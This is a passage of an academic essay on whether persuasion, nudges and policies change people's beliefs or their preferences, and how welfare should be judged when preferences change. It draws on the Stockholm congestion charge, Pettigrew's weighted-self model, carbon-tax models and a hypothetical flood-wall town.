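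Only 18.6 percent of the university's undergraduates had completed the survey, so Cantoni and colleagues later recruited 347 students who had not. The estimated effects went in the same direction for 8 of the 12 groups of questions. But the results were quite different for views on whether ordinary people can choose good leaders, so the finding about unconstrained democracy is less secure than the one about trust.

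The effects lasted after the lessons ended, although the government that wrote the books was still in power. The oldest students had left school almost four years before the survey, and the effects were similar across year groups. Students who had used the new books were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, which fits their greater distrust of markets, but their political behaviour did not differ significantly. From a separate survey, Cantoni and colleagues estimate that the extra trust in local officials might make people 15 to 20 percent less likely to join protests or refuse to pay taxes, assuming that the link between trust and protest is the same for these students.

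Most of the successful changes look like changes of belief. Whether officials take bribes is a question of fact, and China's level of democracy is largely one too. The new books also added facts. They used the word "election" 120 times, compared with twice in the old books, and students who had used them knew more about China's elections. Students' greater scepticism about markets may include a change in what they wanted, but they could also have come to believe that markets work less well. To separate the two, researchers would have to give students accurate information about bribery and markets and then ask their views again.

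### Stockholm's congestion charge

In a trial from January to July 2006, Stockholm charged drivers to enter or leave the inner city. Seven weeks after the trial ended, residents voted on whether to bring the charge back. Jonas Eliasson, the scheme's engineer, recalls in TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide* that just before the trial, only 34 percent expected to vote for permanent charges. Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020) puts the figure at 43 percent. In the referendum, 53 percent voted in favour. Support then rose to 66 percent in 2007 and over 70 percent in 2013, according to Corporate Knights' *Toward car free cities*.

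Part of the early rise may have been a recovery from an unusually low point. ACCESS Magazine (2016) reports that support for the trial fell significantly between 2004 and 2005, before anyone paid the charge. A comparison starting in 2004 would probably show a smaller change.

The removal test gives different results for driving and for voting. Traffic into and out of the inner city fell by 22 percent during the trial, but returned almost to its old level when the trial ended. Most drivers had responded to the price without losing their taste for driving. But support for the charge lasted after the trial ended. No charge was in force on the day of the referendum, so those who voted for it were not just accepting the status quo.

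Stockholm residents' beliefs about the congestion charge probably changed. *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* (2008) concludes that attitudes shifted mainly because personal experience taught people what the charge meant for their own well-being, rather than because they better understood its concrete effects. If so, a driver could want short journeys and low costs as much as before but discover that paying the charge bothered her less than she had feared. Newspaper articles also became more positive during the trial, so some people may have followed the opinions around them.

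The referendum was a payment test for only some voters. According to *The Stockholm congestion charges*, a review of the first five years, each crossing cost between €1 and €2, up to a maximum of €6 a day. Daily car commuters who voted for the charge accepted that cost, while people who always cycled could support it without paying anything. To apply the test properly, we would need to know how regular drivers voted.

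Asking people whether the trial had changed their minds would not be enough. In *The role of attitude structures, direct experience and reframing for the success of congestion pricing*, Eliasson (2014) found that people considerably underestimated how much their own behaviour and attitudes had changed. This is a problem for anyone trying to learn a town's earlier preferences from its residents' memories.

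### Incentives and moral motives

Charges and payments can also change people's motives when nobody intends it. Suppose 30 residents of the flood-wall town fill sandbags every autumn because they consider it their duty, and the council starts to pay them a small hourly wage. Some may come to see this as badly paid work and stay at home. Economists call this weakening of the moral motive crowding out. An incentive can also strengthen such a motive. For example, a small fine for leaving a flood gate open might convince residents that their neighbours take the matter seriously.

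Bowles and Sandra Polania-Reyes reviewed the experimental evidence in 2012 and, as Mattauch and Hepburn report, found that incentives meant to increase contributions to public goods often backfire. In nine of the studies, the incentives appear to have changed people's preferences, not only how they approached the decision. Mattauch and Hepburn think the same could happen in climate policy, because some people already want to protect the climate for its own sake.

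In the town, the council could test this by ending the payment. If all 30 volunteers came back, the money had probably changed only how they saw the work while they were being paid. If only 20 came back, the other ten might have lost their sense of duty. But they might also have got out of the habit, or concluded from the payments that the council could afford to hire someone. Because an incentive can also give people information, ending the payment would not be enough to show whether the volunteers' preferences had changed.

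Appeals to conscience are an alternative to incentives, but the evidence for them is mixed too. Feldman and Kaplan describe a well-known 1967 experiment in which Richard Schwartz and Sonya Orleans found that persuading people to pay their taxes worked better than threatening to punish them. Feldman and Kaplan also cite a more controlled experiment published in 1973 that reached the opposite conclusion.

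### Why it matters which one changed

Correcting a false belief usually needs less justification than changing what a person cares about. Suppose the chance of a flood really is 32 percent, and the council's course convinces the resident of this. She will then support the wall because of concerns she already had. The council can justify the course to her by pointing out that she would have wanted the wall before the course if she had known the true risk.

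If the course instead raises the weight she gives to future residents from 0.5 to 0.8, the council has no such answer. By her earlier standards the wall was not worth its cost, and she had made no mistake about the river. The council would need another justification, such as the interests of the people who will live behind the wall, or her prior consent to a course that might change her values.

Only true beliefs have this advantage. Cantoni and colleagues showed that students came to think bribery was less common, but not whether it really was less common than they had thought. A government that wins support by teaching falsehoods makes people worse at pursuing their own goals, and this may be harder to defend than openly trying to change their values. A council can also mislead people with true statements, for example by describing every past flood and never mentioning what the tax cut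 would pay for.

Teaching people a true belief can still impose a burden on them. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* describes how the small Green party forced through a trial of congestion charges despite public opposition and the mayor's promise not to introduce them. Drivers then had to pay the charge for seven months to learn how they felt about it. In the city's favour, the trial had a fixed end, and the charge was not in force on the day of the referendum, so voters could reject it by keeping the status quo.

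The tests often will not show whether a programme changed beliefs or preferences. When they don't, the council should have to defend the programme as though it had changed preferences. Otherwise a council could avoid the stricter standard for changing preferences by calling any such campaign public information.

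## Whether to judge a change by a person's earlier or later preferences

Suppose the council's course really did make the resident of the flood-wall town care more about future people, raising the wall's value to her from 10 units to 16. The wall would cost 15 units, so the course led her to accept a bad bargain by her old preferences but a slightly good one by her new ones. Neither judgment rests on a mistake about the river. Deciding which should count is hard even for one person, so we leave her neighbours out for now.

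### Passing the test by changing the judge

Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" test relies on a person's later judgment. As the philosopher Richard Pettigrew spells it out in *Nudging for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate blog, 2021), a government may nudge someone who would agree to the nudge afterwards, given time to reflect, all the relevant information, and no biases or trouble with numbers. These conditions guard against confusion but don't protect the person's earlier values, because someone can meet all of them while judging the nudge by values they have only just acquired.

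Pettigrew imagines that he is keen to stay child-free when the government nudges him into adopting a child. He comes to love the child and is glad that he adopted, so the nudge passes if it is judged by his later preferences. Even subliminal messages or emotional blackmail might pass, if he valued the result enough.

Adopting a child is a transformative experience, a term associated with the philosopher L. A. Paul. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, a person who has such an experience learns what it is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and her core preferences or goals change. The entry's example is falling in love for the first time. Emigrating may also be transformative. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi which suggests that emigrants' values shift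 towards those of the society they join.

Sunstein now accepts, in *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein 2025), that his test gives no unique answer when a choice is transformative, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. If the government had nudged Pettigrew to stay child-free, he would probably have been content with that too, just as Sunstein's Mary was content with either health plan. Paul and Sunstein think a direct appeal to people's welfare might settle some of these cases, though they see serious questions about whether two such different lives can be compared at all.

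Discovering what a new life is like may also be valuable, even if that life turns out to be hard. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* discusses this idea in connection with Paul's 2014 book. The value of discovery could be a good reason to choose such a life for oneself, but it is a much weaker reason for a government to choose it for someone else. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi has argued that people have a right to make these discoveries for themselves, and that others may override this right only for weightier reasons. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025) disputes every part of his account.

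Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, finds the test ambiguous. It could require that people actually be better off and recognise it, or only that they believe they are. If belief is enough, a designer can pass the test by changing what people believe about their own lives; otherwise, we need a standard of being better off that does not depend on their approval. Sunstein has since written that the aim is people's actual welfare, and he treats their own judgments as good but imperfect evidence of it. Hausman agrees, but points out that somebody then has to say which choices generally do people good.

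### Asking before, after, or both times

An obvious fix is to ask people before the change, when the designer could not yet have influenced their answers. A nudge they would approve in advance is likely to serve ends they already have. Pettigrew would have refused the nudge to adopt.

But earlier preferences also have causes, some of them bad. A girl who grows up where girls do not go to school might tell a visiting teacher that she does not want to read. This may be an adaptive preference, one she formed because other people restricted her options. If only her earlier preferences count, the teacher must not try to interest her in books, and the people who kept her out of school will have decided for her.

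Earlier preferences can also be a poor guide when nobody has done anything wrong. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a free trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety. It seems foolish for him to pay the £50 because of his present tastes, since he will be ninety when he takes the trip.

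Erik's case suggests we should ask the later person, who will live with the result and know what it is like. But people often become attached to whatever they get. Pettigrew gives the example of Deborah, who wants a baby and has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without this risk. She strongly prefers to wait. Yet if she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and be glad she had that child and not another.

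Deborah would be reasoning terribly if she concluded that she may as well become pregnant now. She would also be glad if she waited, so her later approval does not distinguish between the two options. A test based only on later preferences ignores her present preference, which does distinguish between them.

We could require approval at both times. This would rule out the nudge to adopt and Deborah's early pregnancy, but Pettigrew and another philosopher, Krister Bykvist, have found cases in which it goes wrong as well. Suppose that a man slightly prefers becoming a parent to staying child-free. If he becomes a parent, he will find that life much worse than he expected, but he will think even less of the child-free life. Some invented numbers make the case easier to follow:

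| | Value he gives to parenthood | Value he gives to being child-free |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 9 |
| Later, if he stays child-free | 10 | 9 |
| Later, if he becomes a parent | 2 | 1 |

He prefers parenthood both before and after, so a nudge towards it passes the double test. But the nudge moves him from a life he would have valued at 9 to one he values at 2. The test doesn't count this loss because it uses only his ranking of the options, not how much he values each. It also allows the girl's earlier preferences to block her education.

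Some people want their preferences to change. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness and considers joking with friends a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. His wish is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have. Because he wants this change, Gail can defend helping him make it much more easily than the government can defend the nudge to adopt. Still, Pettigrew does not think meta-preferences should always take priority, because they could then override everything else a person values. Someone whose upbringing left her ashamed of harmless pleasures may wish she didn't enjoy them, and it isn't obvious that we should help her stop.

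### Purified preferences and the rational person inside

Another approach is to judge a change by what the person would want if she were correctly informed and reasoned without error, which avoids choosing between her earlier and later preferences. Economists call these her purified preferences.

Purification works well when a choice rests on a false belief. Hausman's example is Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who drinks a cup of wine without knowing it is poisoned. She wanted the wine but did not want to die, so we can call her choice a mistake without questioning anything she cared about.

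Hausman's harder example is a friend on a diet, a borderline diabetic who takes two helpings of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and regrets it the next morning. She knew what was in the mousse and what it might do to her, so she had no false belief to correct. We can call the second helping a mistake by her own standards only if the preference she reports in the morning is her real one. She believes it is, but Hausman points out that she could be wrong. She may be a lover of food who hasn't yet shaken off an ascetic upbringing.

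The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden made a more general objection in 2016, which Hausman sets out. Thaler and Sunstein distinguish real people from "Econs", the perfectly consistent choosers of economics textbooks. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that purification assumes everyone has an inner Econ, with a complete set of stable preferences that faulty psychology stops them from expressing. Behavioural economics itself gives us reason to doubt this. People often rank their options only when they face a choice, and the company, the time of day or the design of the menu influences the ranking. Many value a coffee mug twice as highly once they own it. If such influences help to *form* a preference, an economist who strips them away may find no preference left, and the "purified" preference will be the economist's own invention.

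Hausman disputed this criticism in 2016 but now thinks it is right. His view also counts against Mattauch and Hepburn's claim that defaults don't change underlying preferences. He argues that many employees have no settled preference about retirement plans, and that the default helps create one. The "as judged by themselves" test still works for people like Sunstein's professor Edna, who knew what she wanted before anyone nudged her.

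Pettigrew is more willing than Hausman to distinguish what people value from what they happen to want at the moment. He compares two atheists who call for a priest as they are dying. Bill has been proud all his life of facing death without religion, and calls the priest in a surge of terror. Brenda had found God a few days earlier while looking at Michelangelo's *Pietà*. Pettigrew thinks that Brenda's values have changed, while Bill still has his old ones and fear is stopping him from acting on them. His evidence is that temptation makes people feel torn, which they would have no reason to feel if they had simply swapped one set of values for another.

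This distinction is sensible, and it still holds despite the finding that people construct many of their preferences, because a person may have firm views on God and none on pension funds. But it helps designers less than it helps Bill, because Bill can perhaps tell that he is torn, while an official who knows only that Bill asked for a priest can't tell whether he is.

### A standard that does not depend on preferences

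Hausman proposes to judge nudges by whether they improve people's well-being, even if the people themselves disagree. He relies on rules of thumb about what is usually good for people. A cafeteria owner who puts the fruit in front of the mousse needs to know only that fruit is healthier, that health is good, and that mousse has no other generally important benefit. The owner doesn't need to know what any particular customer really wants. Hausman also thinks the "Look right" signs painted on London's streets are justified if they prevent accidents.

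Hausman considers such rules a questionable basis for coercion because they have exceptions. He thinks they are good enough for a nudge, since anyone who wants the mousse can still take it.

Sugden objected that rules of thumb cannot justify a policy without some account of what well-being is. Hausman admits that his rules avoid the hard questions about well-being, but replies that the cafeteria owner doesn't need the answers. That seems right about fruit, but the reply is less helpful for transformative choices, because we have no comparable rule about whether people are better off with or without children. Paul and Sunstein's hope that welfare will settle such cases therefore depends on answering the questions that Hausman sets aside.

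A well-being standard can also go wrong when people care about something besides their own well-being. In an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a young Russian count who is a socialist will inherit large estates. He plans to give the land to the peasants who farm it, but fears that he will lose his ideals as he gets older. By any ordinary rule of thumb, he would be better off keeping the estates. A programme that turned young socialists into contented landlords would therefore pass the test if we considered only its effects on the landlords. Hausman is not committed to approving of this programme, because he offers his standard only for paternalistic nudges, which are meant to benefit the person nudged. But that restriction also puts the flood wall outside his standard.

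### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew gives every stage of a person's life some say in her decisions. He treats a person as a kind of corporation whose members are her past, present and future selves, with the present self as its temporary chief executive. On his view, she should rely on her present beliefs about the facts, because all her selves want to get the facts right and her present beliefs already take her earlier ones into account. But her selves may want different things, so she should average their values.

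In symbols, the value of an option *a* is

*V(a)* = Σₛ *P(s | a)* × Σᵢ *αₛ,ᵢ Uₛ,ᵢ(a)*

Here *s* is a way things might turn out, including how her values might develop, and *P(s | a)* is how likely she now thinks *s* is if she chooses *a*. *Uₛ,ᵢ(a)* is the value her self at time *i* would give to the result. The weights *αₛ,ᵢ* measure how much each self counts, and for each *s* they add up to 1.

A simple case with two selves and no uncertainty shows how the rule works. A woman is deciding whether to emigrate. Staying is worth 6 to her now and would be worth 6 to her later. Moving is worth only 4 to her now, but it would change her values, and the later self whom the move creates would value it at 9. If her present self has weight *w*, her later self has weight 1 − *w*. Staying then scores 6 whatever the weights are, while moving scores

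4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*

This is more than 6 only if *w* is below 0.6.

| Weight on the present self | Staying | Moving | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 7 | Moving |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 | Moving |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6 | Neither |
| 0.7 | 6 | 5.5 | Staying |

The values are the same in every row, so the result depends only on the weights. Pettigrew's own example has the same structure. Aneri can become a conservation officer, which all her selves would value at 6, or a police officer, which her past and present selves value at 2. Police training tends to make people value conformity more, and after it her later self would value the job at 18. She should join the police only if that later self has a weight above (6 − 2)/(18 − 2), or one quarter. The same formula gives a threshold of (6 − 4)/(9 − 4) = 0.4 for the emigrant's later self, which means her present self's weight must be below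 0.6.

The rule works in the cases where the simpler tests failed. Under it, the man who would become a disappointed parent should stay child-free unless his present self gets more than seven-eighths of the weight. Deborah should wait, because her later selves would be equally happy with either child and her present self prefers to wait.

It also explains why later approval is a poor guide. Approval compares what somebody has with what she *would* have had, both judged by her new values. Pettigrew's rule compares how much she would value the life she got in each case. He illustrates the difference with two imaginary pills. The first makes you love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, but you get the sorbet. The second makes you hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and you get the ice cream. The first outcome is clearly better, because you will love your dessert even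 though you would prefer the ice cream. In the second, you will be glad not to have the sorbet, but you will hate what you are eating.

The rule averages the values of different selves, so we have to measure them on the same scale, and some philosophers doubt that this is possible. Pettigrew defends such comparisons, but a small error in them can change the result. If the emigrant's later value should have been 7 instead of 9, moving would win only if *w* were below one third.

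People who construct their preferences on the spot may not have values as definite as these. Pettigrew concedes that assuming precise numbers is a strong assumption, and leaves open how to combine the values of different selves when those values are vaguer. If we know only that the later self would value the move at somewhere between 7 and 11, equal weights give it a score between 5.5 and 7.5. Staying scores 6, which falls within that range, so the rule no longer determines whether to move.

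The result can also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. At every stage of his life he would value adopting her at 2 and not adopting her at 1, so he should adopt. But suppose he also considers whether she will be an introvert or an extrovert, and his feelings about each will shift as he learns more about her. If we average his selves' values for these more detailed outcomes, with equal weights, adoption can score 0 and lose, even though each self would still value it at 2 overall. He responds that we should describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves will care about. The rule then gives a definite answer in principle, but few people choosing a career or a country could list all of that in advance.

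### Who gets how much weight

Pettigrew shows that giving equal weight to a person's past, present and future values can have ugly results. Suppose that a woman in an oppressive society can either campaign against the oppression or train herself to approve of it. Her past, present and future selves would all value the campaign and its modest results at 6. Her past and present selves value going along with the oppression at only 4, but the future self who had learned to approve of it would value that life at 11. The average for going along is (4 + 4 + 11)/3, or about 6.3, which is more than 6, so equal weighting implies that she ought to go along. Pettigrew calls such conclusions monstrous in some cases. He thinks that giving no weight to morally impermissible values would not be enough to fix the problem, because it would still be too easy for people to abandon decent values for others that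 are easier to satisfy.

Pettigrew sets the weights by starting from Parfit's idea that we have reason to care more about the selves to whom we are more closely connected. One connection comes from sacrifice. Pettigrew's character Blandine gave up time with her school friends to practise music and to study, so that she could support herself as a musician. She has since lost interest in music and wants to be a physicist, which her earlier studying has made possible. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide anything by what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies that a student may reasonably consider the wishes of a dead grandmother who worked hard for the student's education, and that Blandine owes her younger self something similar.

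Selves are also connected by shared memories, beliefs and experiences, which usually become fewer over time, so distant selves may count for less. Finally, selves are connected by agreement in values. A later self gets more weight the closer its values are to the present ones, though only values relevant to the decision matter. For example, a woman choosing a career can ignore that she will one day change her mind about opera.

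Agreement in values matters most for preference shaping, because if later selves get less weight the less they agree with present ones, then the more a programme changes people, the less their later approval counts. Pettigrew applies this to Fernando, who can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that he won't want to when he retires. Pettigrew says the older Fernando can't win just by becoming more extreme, because his weight falls as his values move further from the present Fernando's. This works only if the weight falls fast enough to offset the strength of his objection, which depends on how we turn distance in values into weight.

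Pettigrew does not claim that rationality requires any of these weights. He finds few firm limits on them, and those he finds are closer to moral requirements than to rational ones. For instance, a present self owes future selves some weight because its decisions affect them, but it may favour itself to some extent.

The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks that this leaves the rule offering little guidance. In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022), she invents Fernanda, who is Fernando in reverse. Fernanda now wants to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits, but knows that when she retires she would prefer to give the money to charity. If closeness to present values sets the weights, she should bind herself to buying the portraits. Burri finds it at least as reasonable to give more weight to her later self, whose values are morally better. Pettigrew's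 rule allows this because it allows almost any weights. Burri objects that most of the guidance therefore comes from the reasons for choosing the weights, and very little from the rule. She recommends the book anyway, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

The girl who does not want to read makes Burri's point more pressing. Weighting by closeness gives the most weight to the self whose wants reflect her lack of schooling, and the least to the educated woman she might become. To get the right answer, we need a judgment that the average does not supply, either that some preferences deserve less weight because of how they arose or that education is good for people whether they want it or not.

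The emigrant at least chooses her own weights. A council that wanted to justify its course could choose weights for its residents that favour the wall, and a company could do the same for the users of an AI system that learns their preferences.

To justify the course by the resident's own preferences, the council would have to choose rather extreme weights. If the course leads to the wall, the result is worth −5 to her earlier self and +1 to her later self, while having neither course nor wall is worth 0 to both. If *w* is her earlier self's share of the weight, the course is worthwhile for her only if 1 − 6*w* is above 0, so *w* must be less than one sixth. None of Pettigrew's grounds supports a weight that low for the self who has to decide whether to take the course. The council's better argument is that the wall will protect other people, whom this calculation counts only as far as she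 cares about them.

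## Comparing outcomes for a society whose preferences will change

The council has to decide for the whole town, and its programme will change the preferences of only some residents. Economists often handle such decisions by estimating how much each person gains from each outcome and adding up the gains. Suppose each of the 100 adults gets 2 units of welfare from the option they want and 1 unit from the other.

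Before the programme, 40 residents want the wall and 60 want the tax cut, so the wall scores 40 × 2 + 60 × 1 = 140. The other totals are calculated the same way.

| | Wall | Tax cut |
|---|---|---|
| By the earlier preferences | 140 | 160 |
| By the later preferences | 165 | 135 |

The tax cut scores higher by the earlier preferences, and the wall scores higher by the later ones. The council's supporters may instead want to compare what would happen with and without the programme. Without it, the town gets the tax cut and scores 160. With it, the town gets the wall and scores 165, so the programme seems to leave the town 5 units better off.

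### Where the 5 units come from

We can check this by dividing the residents into three groups.

| | Tax cut, no programme | Wall, after the programme | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 who always wanted the wall | 40 | 80 | +40 |
| 35 who always wanted the tax cut | 70 | 35 | −35 |
| 25 who switched | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Everyone | 160 | 165 | +5 |

The 25 who switched break even only because we assumed that getting the wall is worth exactly as much to them now as getting the tax cut would have been before. The votes are no evidence for this. If a satisfied new preference is worth 2 − *d* units instead of 2, the programme's gain is 5 − 25*d*. The gain falls to zero when *d* is 0.2, which means the new preference is worth 10 percent less to them than the old one. It also falls to zero if their earlier selves get a fifth of the weight in Pettigrew's average.

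Each of the 25 loses a unit if we judge both outcomes by the earlier preferences, and gains a unit if we judge both by the later ones. This difference alone explains why the town is 20 units worse off in the first case and 30 units better off in the second.

Comparing a person before and after their preferences change is much like comparing two different people, which many economists would rather not do. Gowdy argues in *The Revolution in Welfare Economics and Its Implications for Environmental Valuation* that endogenous preferences are one reason welfare economics can't avoid such comparisons.

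The supporters' method would also give the town a score of 175 after the rival council's budgeting course, which raised support for the tax cut from 60 to 75. That is 10 units more than the flood-wall programme and, oddly, 15 more than doing nothing, although the town gets the same tax cut with or without the course. A programme that persuaded everybody to want the same thing would score 200, whatever that thing was, if the council then supplied it.

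### Carbon taxes and changing tastes

Climate policy raises the same problem on a larger scale. VoxEU's *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous* gives the example of meat. If people have a strong and unchanging taste for it, a policy that makes them eat less reduces their welfare, environmental benefits aside. Mattauch and Hepburn argue that tastes will change over the decades that climate policy must cover. Models that assume fixed tastes may therefore overestimate the cost of cutting emissions.

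Mattauch, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences*, put this into a simple model. A consumer divides her income between a clean good, *C*, and a dirty good, *D*, and her utility is

*U* = [(*αC*)^*γ* + ((1 − *α*)*D*)^*γ*]^(1/*γ*)

Here *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much she appreciates the clean good, and *γ* reflects how easily one good can replace the other. A tax *τ* on the dirty good raises its price and may also change her appreciation from *α* to *α* + *βτ*. The tax strengthens her wish to protect the environment if *β* is positive and crowds it out if *β* is negative.

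An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose both goods cost 1 before tax, *γ* is 0.5 and *α* is 0.3. Without a tax, she buys three units of the clean good for every seven of the dirty one. The government wants her to buy equal amounts.

| Effect of the tax on her preferences | Tax needed |
|---|---|
| Strengthens them (*β* = 0.1) | about 40 percent |
| None (*β* = 0) | about 53 percent |
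| Crowds them out (*β* = −0.1) | 100 percent |

Crowding out makes some targets impossible to reach. No tax would make this consumer buy 20 percent more of the clean good than of the dirty one, because beyond a certain point, raising the tax weakens her motivation by more than the price change can make up for. If her preferences were fixed, a tax of about 67 percent would be enough.

The evidence on the direction of the effect is mixed. Mattauch and colleagues cite a study by Bruno Lanz and others in which a carbon price of £19 per tonne on food weakened people's own motivation. To make up for this, the price would have had to rise by as much as £48. But in Sweden and British Columbia, carbon taxes changed behaviour more than equally large rises in the petrol price would have. That fits a change in values, but drivers may just have paid more attention to the tax.

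None of these calculations requires anyone to compare welfare under old and new preferences, because the government has already chosen its target. We do need that comparison to judge whether the consumer is better off. Mattauch and colleagues note that her utility can rise if she comes to value the cheaper good more. Suppose she has an income of 100, the clean good costs 2 and the dirty good costs 1. With *γ* still at 0.5, her utility is 75 if *α* is 0.5, 90 if *α* falls to 0.2, and 60 if *α* rises to 0.8. An advertising campaign for the dirty good would therefore count as benefiting her, and one for the clean good as harming her.

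The model can still favour clean tastes, because pollution does damage that the consumer ignores when she shops. The argument for changing her tastes then depends on that damage, because her satisfaction alone is not enough to support it. Mattauch and colleagues call it a heroic assumption that we can put a number on appreciation.

### Trams, motorways and electric cars

Their transport example has two generations. The first pays for low-carbon infrastructure such as tram lines. The second finds low-carbon travel cheaper and also grows up liking it more. If planners consider only the lower price of travel, they will underestimate the value of the investment.

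Building motorways can lead people to like driving, just as building a tram can lead them to like trams. If the second generation's acquired taste counts as a benefit of the tram, it should also count as a benefit of the motorway. The tram's advantage is again that it pollutes less.

Mattauch and Hepburn describe a harder choice, between two transport systems that can't be ranked by their carbon emissions. One city builds its transport around electric cars and another around walking, cycling and public transport, and both run on renewable energy. The two systems differ in privacy, comfort, health and how much people see of each other. People who grow up with either one may well come to prefer it.

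A planner could compare the two cities by asking residents which transport preferences they would like to have. But residents may have no such meta-preferences, or may not realise that a street plan will change what they want. Mattauch and Hepburn prefer to look for fundamental preferences, such as those for comfort, reliability and privacy, which might stay the same while tastes in vehicles change. A planner could use these to rule out a slow and unreliable system, but not to decide how much privacy to give up for how much comfort.

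Alternatively, planners could choose whichever system makes people happier or healthier. A change of taste would then matter only through its effects on those goals. Mattauch and Hepburn consider this promising, though they admit that little is known about how the causes of happiness will change over such long periods. Planners would also have to decide which goals count, a judgment economists wanted to avoid by relying on preferences.

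Mattauch and colleagues mention another method, equivalent income. A person's equivalent income is the income that, at a fixed set of prices, would be just as good for her as what she has. This gives a common unit for people with different tastes. However, the method treats two people with the same equivalent income as equally well off, so it needs something like the assumption that made the 25 residents break even.

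### Improvements that never go in circles

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker has looked for conditions under which we can still speak of progress when preferences change. He starts from a series of moves, each of which a person prefers when she makes it. Such a series can lead her back to where she started. A woman in the city may long for the country, move there, then long for the city and move back, and each move is an improvement by her preferences at the time. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, quote a writer's similar childhood fantasy, in which he could walk between any two points without going uphill because the landscape kept changing as he walked.

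Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, shows that such circles can't occur if preferences are "adaptive" and also satisfy continuity, non-satiation (people always want more of something) and a technical condition he calls regularity. He uses "adaptive" more broadly than we have so far, to mean that people tend to value their present position more highly than they would if they were in a different one, whether or not anybody restricted their options.

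*Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker, 2014) proves that if there are no circles, there is a function *V* that stays the same when preferences change. Whenever *V(y)* is greater than *V(x)*, a person can get from *x* to *y* through a series of steps, each of which she welcomes when she takes it. The result also holds in the other direction. Such comparisons therefore work if and only if preferences are adaptive.

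This approach may do better than most with the girl who does not want to learn to read. She might refuse to go to school but enjoy one story, then ask for another, and then want to read one herself. If she would welcome each step and not want to go back, von Weizsäcker's method counts the whole sequence as progress without favoring either her first preference or her last.

The method helps the council less. The first majority would not choose to move from the tax cut to the wall, and the second would not choose to move back, so the method does not rank the two. It might if there were more options, such as a wall that the town could raise a little each year. The council changed the residents' preferences before offering them the wall, so they did not discover that they liked it by moving towards it.

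Von Weizsäcker also argues that adaptive preferences are necessary for institutions to be stable and legitimate. The claim about stability seems right, since people who grow used to an institution are less likely to overthrow it. The claim about legitimacy is more doubtful, because people can also grow used to a bad institution.

### Judging the procedure instead

Viktor Vanberg, another economist, thinks economists should judge markets and political systems by whether they respond to people's voluntary and informed choices, not by adding up welfare. He distinguishes between treating people as the ones who choose and treating them as sources of data on utility, from which an expert computes the best outcome. People can only choose by the preferences they have at the time, so he does not think changing preferences are a special problem. On this view, both of the town's votes were valid when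 residents cast them, and the score of 165 against 160 is irrelevant.

This avoids comparing the satisfaction of old and new preferences, but it depends heavily on what counts as an informed choice. In a 2013 study, Halpern and colleagues asked terminally ill patients to choose between care aimed at comfort and care aimed at prolonging life. When the form had comfort already ticked, 77 percent chose comfort, compared with 43 percent when the other option was ticked. The researchers then told the patients that they had assigned the defaults at random, and let them choose again. Only 2 of 132 changed their answers. Perhaps many had come to agree with what they had chosen, but telling them about the defaults did not remove the influence of the form.

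We also can't use Vanberg's approach to decide which of the two rival councils to support if each gives accurate information and holds a free vote. We can use it to ask whether the residents agreed to rules that allow a council to run such courses, but that question is about authority, and answering it wouldn't show whether the wall leaves the town better off.

### Adding a moral standard

*A Reformulation of Normative Economics for Models with Endogenous Preferences* keeps the welfare calculation but adds a "moral evaluation function", which ranks outcomes by the virtues they express, regardless of what anyone prefers. Society judges outcomes by a combination of the two. The paper tests the idea in a simulated model in which parents care about their children, and the children's patience depends on what happens in the model. Maximising welfare alone can then lead to an outcome that a society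 valuing virtue would not want, while the combined standard avoids this.

In the town, the flood-wall programme scores 165 and the rival's budgeting course scores 175. If concern for later generations adds *M* units to the flood-wall programme's score, it wins when *M* is more than 10. Stating *M* explicitly is honest, because anyone can see that the result depends on a moral judgment and can argue about the size of *M*.

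But the calculation can't supply *M*. The rival council might award its own bonus for thrift. If the residents vote on the moral ranking instead, a course that taught them to admire foresight would affect that vote too. The moral standard is independent of people's preferences only if somebody can defend it with reasons that don't depend on its popularity.

### Treating preferences as a range

*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (*Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, 2026) argues that methods designed for nudges fail when a policy is large. When a man chooses cake in the cafeteria and later regrets it, we can check which choice better fits his other attitudes. If he is training for a marathon, that is probably fruit. This method works because moving the cake to another shelf doesn't change his commitment to running.

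A car-free city centre is different. Many residents of Ljubljana objected when the city announced one, but approval was high once the city had introduced it. Residents may have learned that their fears were wrong, but living without cars may also have changed how much they liked being outdoors and how much they cared about getting to work quickly. If so, there is no fixed set of attitudes we can use to decide which of their opinions was the real one.

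The article proposes that we stop looking for a person's real preference. A man might be willing to sell a football ticket for €20 when he is thinking about his career and for €30 when he is thinking about the game. If neither frame of mind involves a mistake, we should say that the ticket is worth between €20 and €30 to him. A friend who can get him one for €10 should do so, because that is a good deal at either end of the range.

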